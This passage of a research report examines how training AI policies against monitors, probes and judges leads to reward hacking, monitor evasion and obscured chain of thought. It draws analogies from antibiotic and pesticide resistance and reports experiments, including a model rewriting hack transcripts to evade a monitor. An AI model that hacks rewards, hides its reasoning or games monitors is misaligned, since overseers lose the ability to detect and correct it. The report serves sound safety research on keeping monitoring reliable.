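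Even that decline may be incomplete. Once the hack becomes too rare to appear in GRPO's sampled groups, the penalty no longer reduces its frequency. If the hack started at one in a million and A's turn reduced it only to one in 100,000, it would be ten times more common at the start of B's next turn than at the start of training. Changes to shared parameters could reduce its frequency further or keep it higher, so the calculation doesn't show how quickly a real policy would relearn an old evasion.

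### Retraining the monitor

Rotation reuses monitors that the policy has already been trained against. Retraining produces a new monitor, usually from examples of the policy's recent behaviour, so it can catch a form of evasion that the policy has just learned. This is more like developing a new insecticide for resistant insects than rotating old ones.

The new monitor can only be as good as the labels it learns from. Suppose a policy hacks in 100 of 1,000 responses and the old monitor catches five of them. If the developer uses the old monitor's verdicts as labels, 95 hacks will be labelled as honest, and the new monitor will probably inherit the same blind spot. The labels have to come from another source, such as hidden tests or careful human review. The developer should also keep examples of earlier evasions in the training data, because a monitor trained only on recent hacks may stop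 recognising older ones, and retraining would become a form of slow rotation.

Retraining a probe carries a further risk. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda is more concerned about methods that regularly retrain the probe, for example every 100 steps, than about training against a frozen one. A policy trained against a frozen probe may learn to avoid it, but Nanda expects that a developer could probably train another probe afterwards and use it to check the result. Regular retraining seems more likely to produce a model whose internal representations are hard for any probe to read. Nanda adds that retraining would probably also make the method more effective, which makes the choice difficult.

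An invented example shows how retraining a probe could either encourage honesty or lead to lies that probes can't detect. Suppose lies differ from honest answers in three independent features of the policy's activations, and probes that each read one feature rank a lie above an honest answer 92%, 86% and 76% of the time. If the developer freezes the probe that reads the strongest feature, the policy could keep lying undetected by removing that difference. A new probe could then read the second feature and still rank a lie above an honest answer 86% of the time. If the developer retrains the probe whenever it fails, the policy has to remove all three differences to keep lying undetected, and honesty may be easier to learn. But if the policy does remove all three, no probe of this kind can do better than chance.

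One commenter on the post doubts that refreshing a probe deserves special concern. The commenter says training against a probe can have three outcomes: the policy improves without moving its representations, it moves them to where a refreshed probe can still read them, or it moves them to where such probes can't. The commenter argues that a policy that has once moved its representations to where a new probe can read them will probably do so again, so each refresh carries much the same risk as the first. Nanda replies that repeated refreshing puts much more pressure on whether the representations are readable at all, and will eventually make them unreadable.

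The disagreement is about how far evasion of one probe carries over to others. Another commenter suspects that it carries over more when a probe's score is used only as a reward than when gradients are sent through the probe. In this commenter's view, gradients would mostly break that particular probe, whereas reinforcement learning might teach the policy to avoid thoughts that set off probes in general. If so, even a frozen probe could be hard to replace after training. Nanda considers training without gradients through the probe less concerning but treats the question as open. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* concludes that a new probe is useful for evaluation only to the extent that its failures differ from those of the probe used in training.

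Nanda also expects retraining a probe mid-run to be awkward for leading developers, because their training systems are complex and mistakes are expensive. A commenter disagrees and estimates that the changes would take a few days. Labelling the policy's new evasions could well be harder than making those changes.

### Comparisons still to be made

None of the training experiments described so far rotated separate monitors, chose a monitor at random for each response, or repeatedly retrained a monitor on the policy's evasions. They do not cover all the work on refreshed probes and updated reward models, so relevant tests may exist elsewhere.

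Two earlier results come closest to testing rotation. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule to block one of a judge's loopholes, the policy exploited another, so fixing one weakness at a time may not be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, accuracy collapsed even when the evaluator changed along with the policy, though the training wasn't designed to correct the evaluator's errors.

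Nanda lists several open questions, including whether a new probe still works on a model trained against a frozen one, how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients, and whether the damage extends to other interpretability tools. Researchers could test the first by training some policies against a frozen probe and others against one retrained at different intervals. After each run, they would train a new probe on responses labelled by hidden tests. They would then measure the final rate of hacking and the new probe's accuracy to see whether retraining reduces hacking, makes it harder to detect, or does both.

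## Monitors kept out of training

Developers can keep a monitor out of training and use it only to check the trained policy. Training then doesn't reward the policy for evading that monitor in particular. But training against a different monitor can still make the policy harder for the held-out one to read.

### Reserve drugs and held-out monitors

The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts antibiotics into three groups, Access, Watch and Reserve. In *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025* (2025), WHO presents this classification as a tool for monitoring antibiotic use and curbing resistance. According to WHO's *Antibiotics groups*, doctors should give Reserve antibiotics only to specific patients, when every alternative has failed or is unsuitable, and health authorities could track their use to keep them effective.

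By this report's analysis, a held-out monitor has one advantage over a reserve drug. Each treatment with a reserve drug selects for resistance to it, but a developer can run a held-out monitor on every response without affecting the policy. The monitor starts to lose its value only when someone uses its scores to change or choose a model.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes an exchange about why it matters to keep some monitors out of training. Bronson Schoen argues that a developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought (CoT), and then the model's internals. A developer who trains directly on internals and sees the misconduct disappear may have no way left to tell whether the model has only hidden it. Neel Nanda replies that there are many separate methods for examining internals. If simple probes stop working, more complex ones may still work, and a probe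 for one concept may keep working after a probe for another fails. Nanda's argument depends on how much learning to evade one method helps a model evade the others.

### Resistance to a drug nobody has used

The antifungal drug olorofim shows how a medicine could lose its value before doctors use it widely. It is in clinical trials against *Aspergillus fumigatus*, a mould that causes deadly infections. Olorofim blocks an enzyme the mould needs, and so does a new farm fungicide, ipflufenoquin. In *Aspergillus fumigatus strains that evolve resistance to the agrochemical fungicide ipflufenoquin* (2023), van Rhijn, Storer and colleagues exposed a fast-mutating strain of the mould to the fungicide and found nine resistant samples with three different mutations. When they put each mutation into an ordinary strain, the mould also withstood the highest dose of olorofim they tested. Two of the three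 mutations carried no disadvantage when the strains competed without either chemical.

These were laboratory experiments, but experience with the azoles, an older class of antifungals, suggests that the same thing can happen outdoors. Farmers spray related compounds on crops. *Understanding the clinical and environmental drivers of antifungal resistance* reports that 50–71% of azole-resistant *Aspergillus* infections in the Netherlands occur in patients who have never taken azoles, and attributes this mainly to resistant mould in the environment. *The dual role of azoles* warns that a second new antifungal, fosmanogepix, is also closely related to a compound used in agriculture.

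Cross-resistance can be stronger in one direction than in the other. *Defining Bedaquiline Susceptibility, Resistance, Cross-Resistance and Associated Genetic Determinants* examined tuberculosis samples from patients in South Africa. All nine samples that resisted the drug bedaquiline also resisted clofazimine, but only 9 of the 30 with at least partial resistance to clofazimine showed any resistance to bedaquiline. Bacteria can also resist clofazimine in ways that leave bedaquiline effective.

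Resistance to one drug can make bacteria more vulnerable to another, which biologists call collateral sensitivity. Sakenova, Cacace and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic mapping of antibiotic cross-resistance and collateral sensitivity with chemical genetics*, used data on how the loss of each gene affects *E. coli* to predict 404 cases of cross-resistance and 267 of collateral sensitivity among 40 antibiotics. They tested 70 of these predictions by evolving resistant bacteria and confirmed 64. In 11 of the 38 cross-resistant pairs they tested, some populations became more sensitive to the second drug while others became resistant. The outcome depended on which mutations arose, so testing only one population could have led them to misclassify a pair.

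A developer who reserves a monitor therefore needs to know how training against each monitor in the reward affects it. The result may differ if the reserved monitor and the one in the reward are swapped, and a single run may not be typical.

### Discarding failures or training until they pass

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott gives a simple argument for keeping a test out of training. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce aligned models (ones that behave as intended), and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 training runs.

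| Models | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 runs | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Runs that pass a test kept for the end | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Runs trained until they pass | About 100 | About 900 | About 10% |

The second row follows from the assumptions. The third is MacDermott's judgement, and it depends on the test being so easy to circumvent that a small change lets a misaligned model pass. MacDermott compares this to finding a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. Stopping strangers and asking them will probably find one, but advertising the sentence in advance with a large prize will probably find someone with a translation app.

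Only 18% of runs pass in this example, so a developer would need five or six on average to get one. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that few organisations could afford to throw away many large runs. It also argues that training on a test can change the share of aligned models as well as the accuracy of the test:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

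In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and aligned models are 9 times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Suppose instead that training on the test made 60% of models aligned but taught every model to pass. The test would then be useless, but the developer would have a 60% chance of getting an aligned model and would not have to discard any runs. According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, when a model's values are still forming and it is too weak to fake the right answers. The lie-detector experiments described earlier suggest that a strong enough monitor can have this effect.

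Discarding failures also helps much less when the test is weak or aligned models are rare. MacDermott acknowledges that if 1% of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as the others, just 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Adding tests can help if their errors are independent. In the original example, a second test of the same quality would raise the aligned share from 50% to 90%.

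The calculation also treats each training idea as an independent draw. A commenter on MacDermott's post expects the ideas to succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or hard in general. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do, which still averages 10%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes then has about a 35% chance of an aligned model. The chance is 50% if the first model passes, but about 19% if the first pass comes after ten failures. A long series of failures is evidence that none of the ideas work, so the developer should trust the eventual pass less.

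### How repeated use wears out a held-out monitor

A developer may prefer to repair a failed model rather than discard it. Of MacDermott's 1,000 runs, 810 are misaligned and fail. Suppose the developer adjusts every failed model until it passes, and a fifth of the misaligned ones become aligned while the rest only learn to pass. Then 26% of the final models are aligned, compared with 50% if the developer had discarded the failures. Repairing does better than discarding only if at least about half of the repairs make the model aligned. Even if the developer never used the monitor's score in a reward, repairing models until they pass still selects for passing the monitor.

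Repeated use can make a held-out test misleading even when no model is trying to evade it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled them by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new records. They used half the records for training and held out the rest. They then built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves. It was over 63% accurate on the held-out half because they had already used that half to choose the attributes.

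The remedy is to limit what the analyst learns. When a result on the training data closely matches the result on the held-out data, the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets a figure with random noise added, and can get only a limited number of these figures. With this method, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

A similar limit could apply to pass-or-fail checks with a held-out monitor. Under one of the paper's bounds, the chance of a misleading result can grow in proportion to the number of sequences of results the developer could have seen. Twenty checks allow about a million sequences, but only 211 if the developer has to retire the monitor after its second failure.

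Holding out examples protects against overfitting to a particular set, but a monitor with a systematic blind spot will make the same mistakes on new examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, address this by holding out whole criteria as well as examples. They describe the developer's intentions as a large population of requirements, each with its own data, measure of failure and acceptable limit. The developer trains on some requirements and tests the finished model on others drawn at random.

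By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, 60 new requirements with 35 examples each would be enough for a fairly strict test. A model that exceeded the limit by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, on over 10% of all requirements would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 60. But if ten such models were each given a fresh test, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 40%. So whenever a developer uses the results to choose or change a model, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua require another independent evaluation or an analysis that accounts for the selection. Their guarantee also assumes that the requirements represent what the developer wants. A developer with three or four held-out monitors has far fewer than 60 independent criteria.

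Gentler selection may not solve the problem either. Eicher simulated selection by an alignment test. In the simplest version, stronger selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21%. In a more complex version, deception fell significantly without a loss of test scores only when the evaluator improved, the test adapted and new beliefs kept appearing.

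### Spillover between monitors on a coding task

Training against other monitors can make a held-out monitor less accurate, even if nobody uses the held-out monitor to select models. *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, a post about the output-penalty experiments described earlier, calls this kind of effect "feedback spillover". Experiments published in July 2026 measured the effect among six monitors.

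The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on Python problems where the task reward depended only on a visible test, which hardcoded answers could pass. Honest runs solved only about 60% of the problems, so hardcoding had a clear advantage. In each monitored run, the researchers used one monitor's suspicion score to reduce the reward and held out the other five monitors. Control runs had no monitor in the reward.

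Four of the monitors were language models that gave each response a suspicion score. They were built from two models, each with one version that read only the output and another that also read the CoT. Before training, the weaker model, Anthropic's Haiku 3, had an AUROC of 0.9 on example hacks, and the stronger one, DeepSeek-chat, had 0.99. Random guessing would score 0.5. The other two monitors were probes. One was for deception in general, and the other was trained on human-written hacks and honest solutions to the same problems.

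A probe normally reads the activations of the model in training. Here, the researchers passed the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probes to that copy's activations. Any drop in a probe's accuracy therefore had to come from changes in the text, not from changes in how the policy represented deception internally. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves open how well a probe would work on the trained policy's own activations, where either kind of change could make it fail.

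The researchers distinguished two ways for a monitor to fail. Evasion, in their sense, means that hacks receive lower suspicion scores than before. Degradation means that the monitor becomes worse at separating hacks from honest responses, which they measured with a statistic called d':

d' = (mean score of hacks − mean score of honest responses) ÷ standard deviation of the scores within each group

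The next table uses invented scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. The developer set the threshold at 0.55 before training.

| Monitor after training | Mean score, hacks | Mean score, honest | d' | Hacks flagged | Honest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3 | 93% | 7% |
| Evaded only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3 | 7% | Almost 0% |
| Degraded only | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 93% | 69% |
| Evaded and degraded | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

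The monitor in the second row looks useless at the old threshold, but lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore the original detection rates. No threshold can restore them in the last two rows.

The main results come from runs in which the policy hacked in more than 10% of its responses at some point, so they apply to cases where training fails to prevent hacking. Most monitors degraded slightly even in the control runs, probably because the policy's responses changed as it hacked more. The last column of the table below accounts for this degradation.

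| Monitor in the reward | Evasion of held-out monitors | Change in held-out monitors' d' |
|---|---|---|
| Strong language model | Rare | Most improved |
| Weak language model | Carried over well to the same model reading different text, and mildly to the probes | Probes got worse |
| Probe | Sometimes carried over to language models | All the language models got worse |

The improvement in the first row resembles collateral sensitivity. The third row is more surprising, because training against a probe may have harmed the language models more than it harmed the other probe. But the margins of error were wide, and the researchers could not explain why some held-out monitors degraded more than the monitor used in the reward.

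Policies rarely fooled the strong monitor, and they explored hacking against it mainly when the penalty was very low. When its average suspicion of hacks did fall, the weak monitors' suspicion fell by at least as much. This suggests that a policy able to fool the strongest monitor would fool the others too, but the evidence comes from small drops in score, often from 1.0 to 0.9. The strong monitor's resilience may also depend on it being more capable than the policy, which was fairly small.

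One run shows how a strong monitor can degrade without being fooled. The researchers trained the policy against the weak monitor that read both the CoT and the output. The policy learned to declare, hundreds of times in a response, that its code was perfect and excellent. The weak monitors rated these responses as less suspicious, but the strong monitors rated them as more suspicious. Because the policy made the same claims about honest code, the strong monitors rated that as more suspicious too. For the strong monitor that read both the CoT and the output, d' fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The weak monitors and both probes lost all ability to tell hacks from honest code.

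That fall in AUROC is large in practical terms. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of honest responses would have caught about 98% of hacks before training and about 35% afterwards. A developer who looked only at the scores for hacks would have missed the problem, because those scores stayed high.

The researchers advise against relying heavily on any single figure. They did a few dozen training runs, often with few for each comparison, and used only one starting model and one environment. They also could not have predicted whether training against language models would help or harm probes, or how training against probes would affect language models. The experiments therefore show that spillover happens, but they are not a reliable guide to which monitors are safe to pair.

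### Checking a held-out monitor

Developers who plan to rely on a held-out monitor can first measure its spillover in smaller training runs. Six monitors form 30 ordered pairs, but a single run can test all five held-out monitors at once, so the developer would need six sets of runs and a control, each with several seeds. Testing every combination of tools would still be too expensive, so the researchers hope to find rules that predict which monitors degrade together. Developers could also deliberately plant misbehaviour in models, train them against one detection method, and measure how well the others still detect whatever remains.

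After training, the developer should also set a new threshold for the held-out monitor. In the Qwen experiments, evasion seemed to carry over between monitors more consistently than degradation did, so a monitor that misses many hacks at its old threshold may still be useful at a new one. To choose the new threshold, the developer needs hacks and honest responses from the trained policy, labeled without using any of the monitors.

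Monitors that degraded usually did so gradually, so a few checks during training could reveal the problem before the monitor became useless. But if the developer adjusts training after each check, the monitor is no longer held out. Setting the schedule of checks and a rule for stopping the run in advance would limit how much the results can influence training. The developer could also keep another monitor unused until the end.

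Even after these checks, a low score from a held-out monitor can mean that the monitor has failed. On coding tasks, hidden tests can reveal this and supply the labels for measuring d' and setting the new threshold. For misconduct that no program can check, developers could have people investigate a random sample of responses, including ones that every monitor scored as safe. Investigating only flagged responses would never uncover the hacks that all the monitors miss.

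## Penalising, filtering or only recording what a monitor flags

When a monitor flags a response, the developer can penalise it, only record the flag, stop the run, repair the task that the model exploited, or drop the response from training. These options put different amounts of pressure on the policy to evade the monitor. Doctors and farmers face a similar choice, and much of managing resistance to drugs and pesticides consists of treating less.

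### Treating less in medicine and farming

Antibiotic stewardship programmes try to stop doctors from prescribing antibiotics for illnesses they don't help, such as colds, or for longer than necessary. A 2017 meta-analysis of 32 hospital studies in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* linked these programmes to a drop of about half in infection and colonisation with resistant Gram-negative bacteria. Many of the studies compared hospitals before and after a programme began, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

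Farmers who practise integrated pest management count the pests first and spray only above a damage threshold:

threshold = cost of spraying ÷ (loss per pest × share of pests killed)

If spraying costs $20 per hectare, each insect per plant causes a loss of $10 per hectare, and the spray kills 80% of insects, the threshold is 2.5 insects per plant. This calculation leaves out the cost of resistance, which would raise the threshold.

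By this report's analysis, developers should leave the monitor out of the training reward on tasks where hacking doesn't raise the model's score, such as those with thorough hidden tests, because a penalty there would mostly punish false alarms. On other tasks, they should count damage to the monitor's later usefulness among a penalty's drawbacks, though nobody has a good way to quantify it.

Adaptive cancer therapy goes further and deliberately leaves some treatable cancer in place. Standard treatment often continues until the tumour starts growing again. Like a high antibiotic dose, this can remove the drug-sensitive cells that limit the growth of resistant ones. In adaptive therapy, doctors pause the drug once the tumour has shrunk, let the sensitive cells grow back, and then resume. They aim to control the cancer for longer, without expecting to cure it.

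The best-known trial took place at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Seventeen men with advanced prostate cancer stopped taking the drug abiraterone when a blood marker fell to half its starting level, and resumed when it returned to that level. Their cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress, compared with 14.3 months for 16 similar patients on continuous treatment. Median survival was 58.5 months, compared with 31.3. The men who paused treatment also spent 46% of the time off the drug. However, the trial was small and not randomised, and the men in the comparison group had chosen standard treatment.

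Pausing treatment can also backfire. In a randomised melanoma trial by the American research network SWOG, patients who took breaks from two targeted drugs went a median of 5.5 months before their cancer progressed, compared with 9 months for those who took the drugs continuously. The breaks followed a fixed schedule rather than each tumour's response, so the trial did not directly test adaptive therapy.

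A developer could imitate adaptive therapy by switching the penalty on when hacking becomes common and off when it falls. In the example used for refuges, evasive hacks earn 0.85 more than open ones while the penalty is on and 0.1 less while it is off. To offset evasion's advantage, the penalty would have to stay off at least 8.5 times as long as it stayed on, and the policy would keep hacking throughout. The developer would also lack a good signal for when to switch. The blood marker in the Moffitt trial reflects both resistant and sensitive cells, but a monitor flags only the hacks it can detect.

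### Recording, stopping and repairing

Recording a flag puts no pressure on the policy as long as nobody acts on the record. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of monitoring that it uses only to record flags. A key part of the system detected about 90% of the realistic reward hacks in the test often enough to rate them as severe. It did not reliably catch hacks that completed only the graded part of a task, or one where the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

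Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of the detected hacks to make them less noticeable. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack was still rated severe. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because Anthropic does not train against this monitor. The test would be more realistic if it did, since reinforcement learning also involves many attempts and reinforces the ones that score well.

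Stopping a run discards the policy instead of correcting it. As MacDermott's calculation showed, this can keep a monitor informative where training the policy until it passes would not. A developer can also return to an earlier version of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a case from the company's August 2026 report. Anthropic had built a dataset to teach models to admit misbehaviour, but a bug made it teach the misbehaviour too. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but Anthropic still restarted training of the model it released as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from a point before the faulty data was used.

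Repairing a task removes the reward for exploiting a loophole, even if the model conceals the exploit. If a developer stops a model from replacing the tests, every hack that relied on replacing them no longer earns reward, including those the monitor missed. But the developer can repair only the loopholes that someone finds. Suppose 100 tasks have loopholes, and the monitor reveals 80 of them. After the repairs, the only tasks that still reward hacking are the 20 where the monitor misses it. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz quotes a warning about this effect from Baker and colleagues, who expected it to be very slight and had not observed it.

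Anthropic tries to limit this pressure by keeping three sources of evidence separate. It uses its monitors and audits as an outer test, and does not train against them or tune fixes on them. When they reveal a problem, researchers build a simple evaluation that reproduces it and tune the fix on that evaluation. The training data for the fix come from a third source. For example, after early internal use of Mythos Preview, the company added training tasks that penalise the model for giving itself extra access or exceeding the scope of its work. These tasks do not reward the model for completing the job, so it has less to gain from misbehaving covertly.

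*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a language model describe flagged misbehaviour at several levels of generality. Developers would then turn the description into a principle and train the policy to follow it. According to the post, this should produce less hidden misconduct than penalising the misbehaviour directly, but it offers no experiment that compares the two.

### Why dropping responses still favours hidden hacks

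Dropping a flagged response means removing it from the group before the algorithm calculates advantages. The response then has no direct effect on the policy. In the idealised setting of the replicator equation, if k_i is the share of type i that the developer keeps, then:

rate of change of p_i = p_i × k_i × (r_i − average reward of the kept responses)

Suppose half of a policy's responses are honest attempts, 40% are open hacks and 10% are hidden hacks. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.6, and both kinds of hack earn 1. The monitor flags 90% of open hacks and nothing else, and a penalty subtracts 1 from the reward of each flagged response. The table gives the initial growth rate of each type, which is the rate of change of its share divided by the share itself.

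| Use of the flag | Honest attempts | Open hacks | Hidden hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record it | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Drop the response | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.31 |
| Penalise the response | +0.16 | −0.34 | +0.56 |

Dropping nine-tenths of the open hacks slows their spread but doesn't reverse it, because the remaining hacks earn full reward and the dropped ones aren't penalised. A penalty does reverse it, and honest attempts become more common. Hidden hacks grow in every case and always earn 0.4 more reward than honest attempts. They grow fastest under the penalty because it lowers the average reward that the algorithm compares them with. A penalty is clearly better than dropping responses if the policy starts with no hidden hacks, but if it has them, neither method makes honest attempts the highest-reward option.

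Dropping flagged responses can fail even when the monitor catches every hack, because the remaining responses may reflect the same habits as the ones removed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who let a model learn to hack and then removed the hacks from its responses. Another model trained on the remaining responses still learned to hack.

### A benchmark on LeetCode problems

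A benchmark from December 2025 compared penalising flagged responses with dropping them, which its developers call screening. It used the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as Wong and colleagues' later experiments, and the same loophole, which lets a solution replace the function that tests it. The model trained on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. In every run without a countermeasure, it discovered the loophole within about 100 of the 200 training steps. The resulting models hacked in 79% of evaluations, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also replaced the test function.

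The researchers tried four kinds of monitor: one that used the correct labels, one that used those labels with random errors added, a probe, and a language-model judge (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5). The penalty cancelled the reward for passing the tests. They ran each combination three times and tried two error rates for the monitor with random errors.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Penalty | Screening |
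|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Labels with random errors | 90% or 70% | One of six runs learned to hack | More hacking than with the penalty |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% hacking | One of three runs learned to hack |
| Language-model judge | About 50% | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs learned to hack |

Hacking exceeded 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. If the two methods were equally effective, a gap at least this large in favour of penalties would occur about one time in six. But the difference fits the calculation above, and so does the small rise in hacking under screening with perfect labels. The monitor did not flag correct solutions that also replaced the tests, so this behaviour became more common and led to some full hacks.

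The judge was right only half the time, but it still caught about 85–95% of hacks, and most of its errors were false alarms. These false alarms made the model a worse programmer. On problems without the loophole, less accurate monitors led to lower scores under both methods. At the same accuracy, screening scored about 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties, probably because penalising an honest solution also discourages the good code in it. With perfect labels, both methods produced better programmers than training on tasks that had no loophole, and the researchers could not explain why.

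The failed runs show how each method can go wrong. In the failed penalty run, the monitor missed a tenth of hacks. A caught hack received a reward of 0.5 for correct formatting and a missed one received 3.5, so hacks averaged 0.8. An honest solution that failed the tests received only 0.5, so hacking brought more reward on problems the model couldn't solve. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have cut the average for hacks to −0.1, but it would also have penalised wrongly flagged responses more heavily. In one of the failed screening runs, the monitor discarded more than half of all responses, which gave the few hacks it missed a large influence on each update.

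There were also signs of evasion. In runs where the model learned to hack, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points over the run, while it changed little in the others. In one run with the judge, responses grew much longer than usual, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. There were too few runs to establish that the policy had learned this in response to the monitor.

These results are far better than those of Anwar and colleagues, whose policies hacked in most responses after being trained against a monitor. Anwar's monitor read only the chain of thought (CoT). The LeetCode model wrote no CoT, and its judge read the whole program. Anwar's group had also trained its model to hack beforehand.

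The length of training may matter too. Mowshowitz reports that training against Baker and colleagues' CoT monitor at first produced a more capable agent with no more hacking than the baseline, and that the agent learned to fool the monitor only later. A run of 200 steps may end before this happens. In Wong and colleagues' larger study, most policies learned to hack despite the judges. For conspicuous hacks that start out rare, the benchmark supports penalties over screening, but three short runs per setting cannot show that a penalty is safe.

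### The dispute over training on monitors

Mowshowitz proposes a strict rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on the tools they use to examine that process. Developers need those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. The rule builds on Yudkowsky's argument that such training rewards hidden bad thoughts along with good ones. Mowshowitz adds that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model creates some of the same pressure to evade detection. By that standard, even repairing a flagged task adds some pressure, so the practical advice is to use such findings sparingly.

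Researchers disagree about whether to draw the line at the final output. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to training against detectors of bad outputs too, because it also rewards misconduct that looks good. Neel Nanda would instead have researchers test each method on its merits. A model's internals might reveal things that its outputs cannot, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

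In reply, Bronson Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and considers this burden of proof unreasonable. Nanda answers that outside researchers could easily test for obfuscation, but that if they found it, they would also have to show that the method had failed at its job or damaged a tool worth keeping. That case was easy to make for the CoT, which people can read, but is harder to make for most methods of examining internals.

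Schoen's concern has most force for deception and other misconduct that hidden tests cannot verify.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues that developers should probably train against some monitors if these are strong and varied enough that behaving well is easier for a policy than fooling all of them. The post relies partly on the lie-detector and combined-monitor experiments described earlier. It also cites Kaufmann and colleagues, who classify CoT rewards by how they interact with the output reward. Training reduced monitorability when the two rewards conflicted, as when the output reward favours hacking and the CoT reward penalises any sign of it. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that CoT rewards would not harm monitorability if they were unrelated to the output reward, and would improve it if they supported the output reward.

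This distinction explains more of the evidence than a general rule for or against training on monitors. It also suggests fixing the task reward first, since that removes the conflict. But developers often don't know that a task rewards hacking, so they can't always classify a CoT reward correctly in advance. The post supports training away reward hacking more than training away scheming, in which a model deliberately and covertly pursues its own aims. It says developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming.

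### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

Anthropic has a policy against training on the CoT. In December 2025 it added a note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its public safety report on the model, saying it had followed this policy. The April 2026 risk update listed two exceptions for Mythos Preview. Filters with access to the CoT had selected some of the model's fine-tuning data, and a technical error had given reward code access to the CoT in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

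The company's August report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's review, showed that the problem was more widespread and estimated the share of training episodes with exposed CoT for several models.

| Model | Episodes with exposed CoT |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

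Mowshowitz notes that these are lower bounds. The figure for Mythos Preview is below the 8% reported in April, but it counts only episodes that Anthropic later used in training. Anthropic also admitted that it had several times thought it had removed almost every source of exposure and then found more.

In April, the company did not know whether the error had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it believed the exposure had substantially reduced the model's monitorability. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor detecting it. OpenAI had found little damage from its own accident, so the effect of exposure varies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects the accidents are not the main reason Claude models reveal less in their CoT than OpenAI's models do. Claude sometimes reasons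 in its output, so he thinks training on the output also shapes the reasoning.

Redwood Research estimates that a reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. One method is to inspect 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, the sample will almost certainly include one. If 0.27% are affected, the chance is only about 24%, so small leaks need an automated test. A developer could change only the CoT in many saved episodes and see whether the reward changes.

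### Current policies and newer models

Anthropic says that it does not train directly against its training monitors, alignment audits or deployment monitors, although it uses their findings when fixing problems. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers recommended that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought (CoT). According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the judge used in reinforcement learning could not see the CoT in the original version of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for teaching models to reason about safety rules. An earlier stage does train the model on examples of such reasoning, so OpenAI's approach still shapes the CoT while restricting certain kinds of pressure on it.

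Even if developers keep monitors out of the reward, other influences can still make the CoT harder to monitor. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model also makes it reveal less of its thinking.

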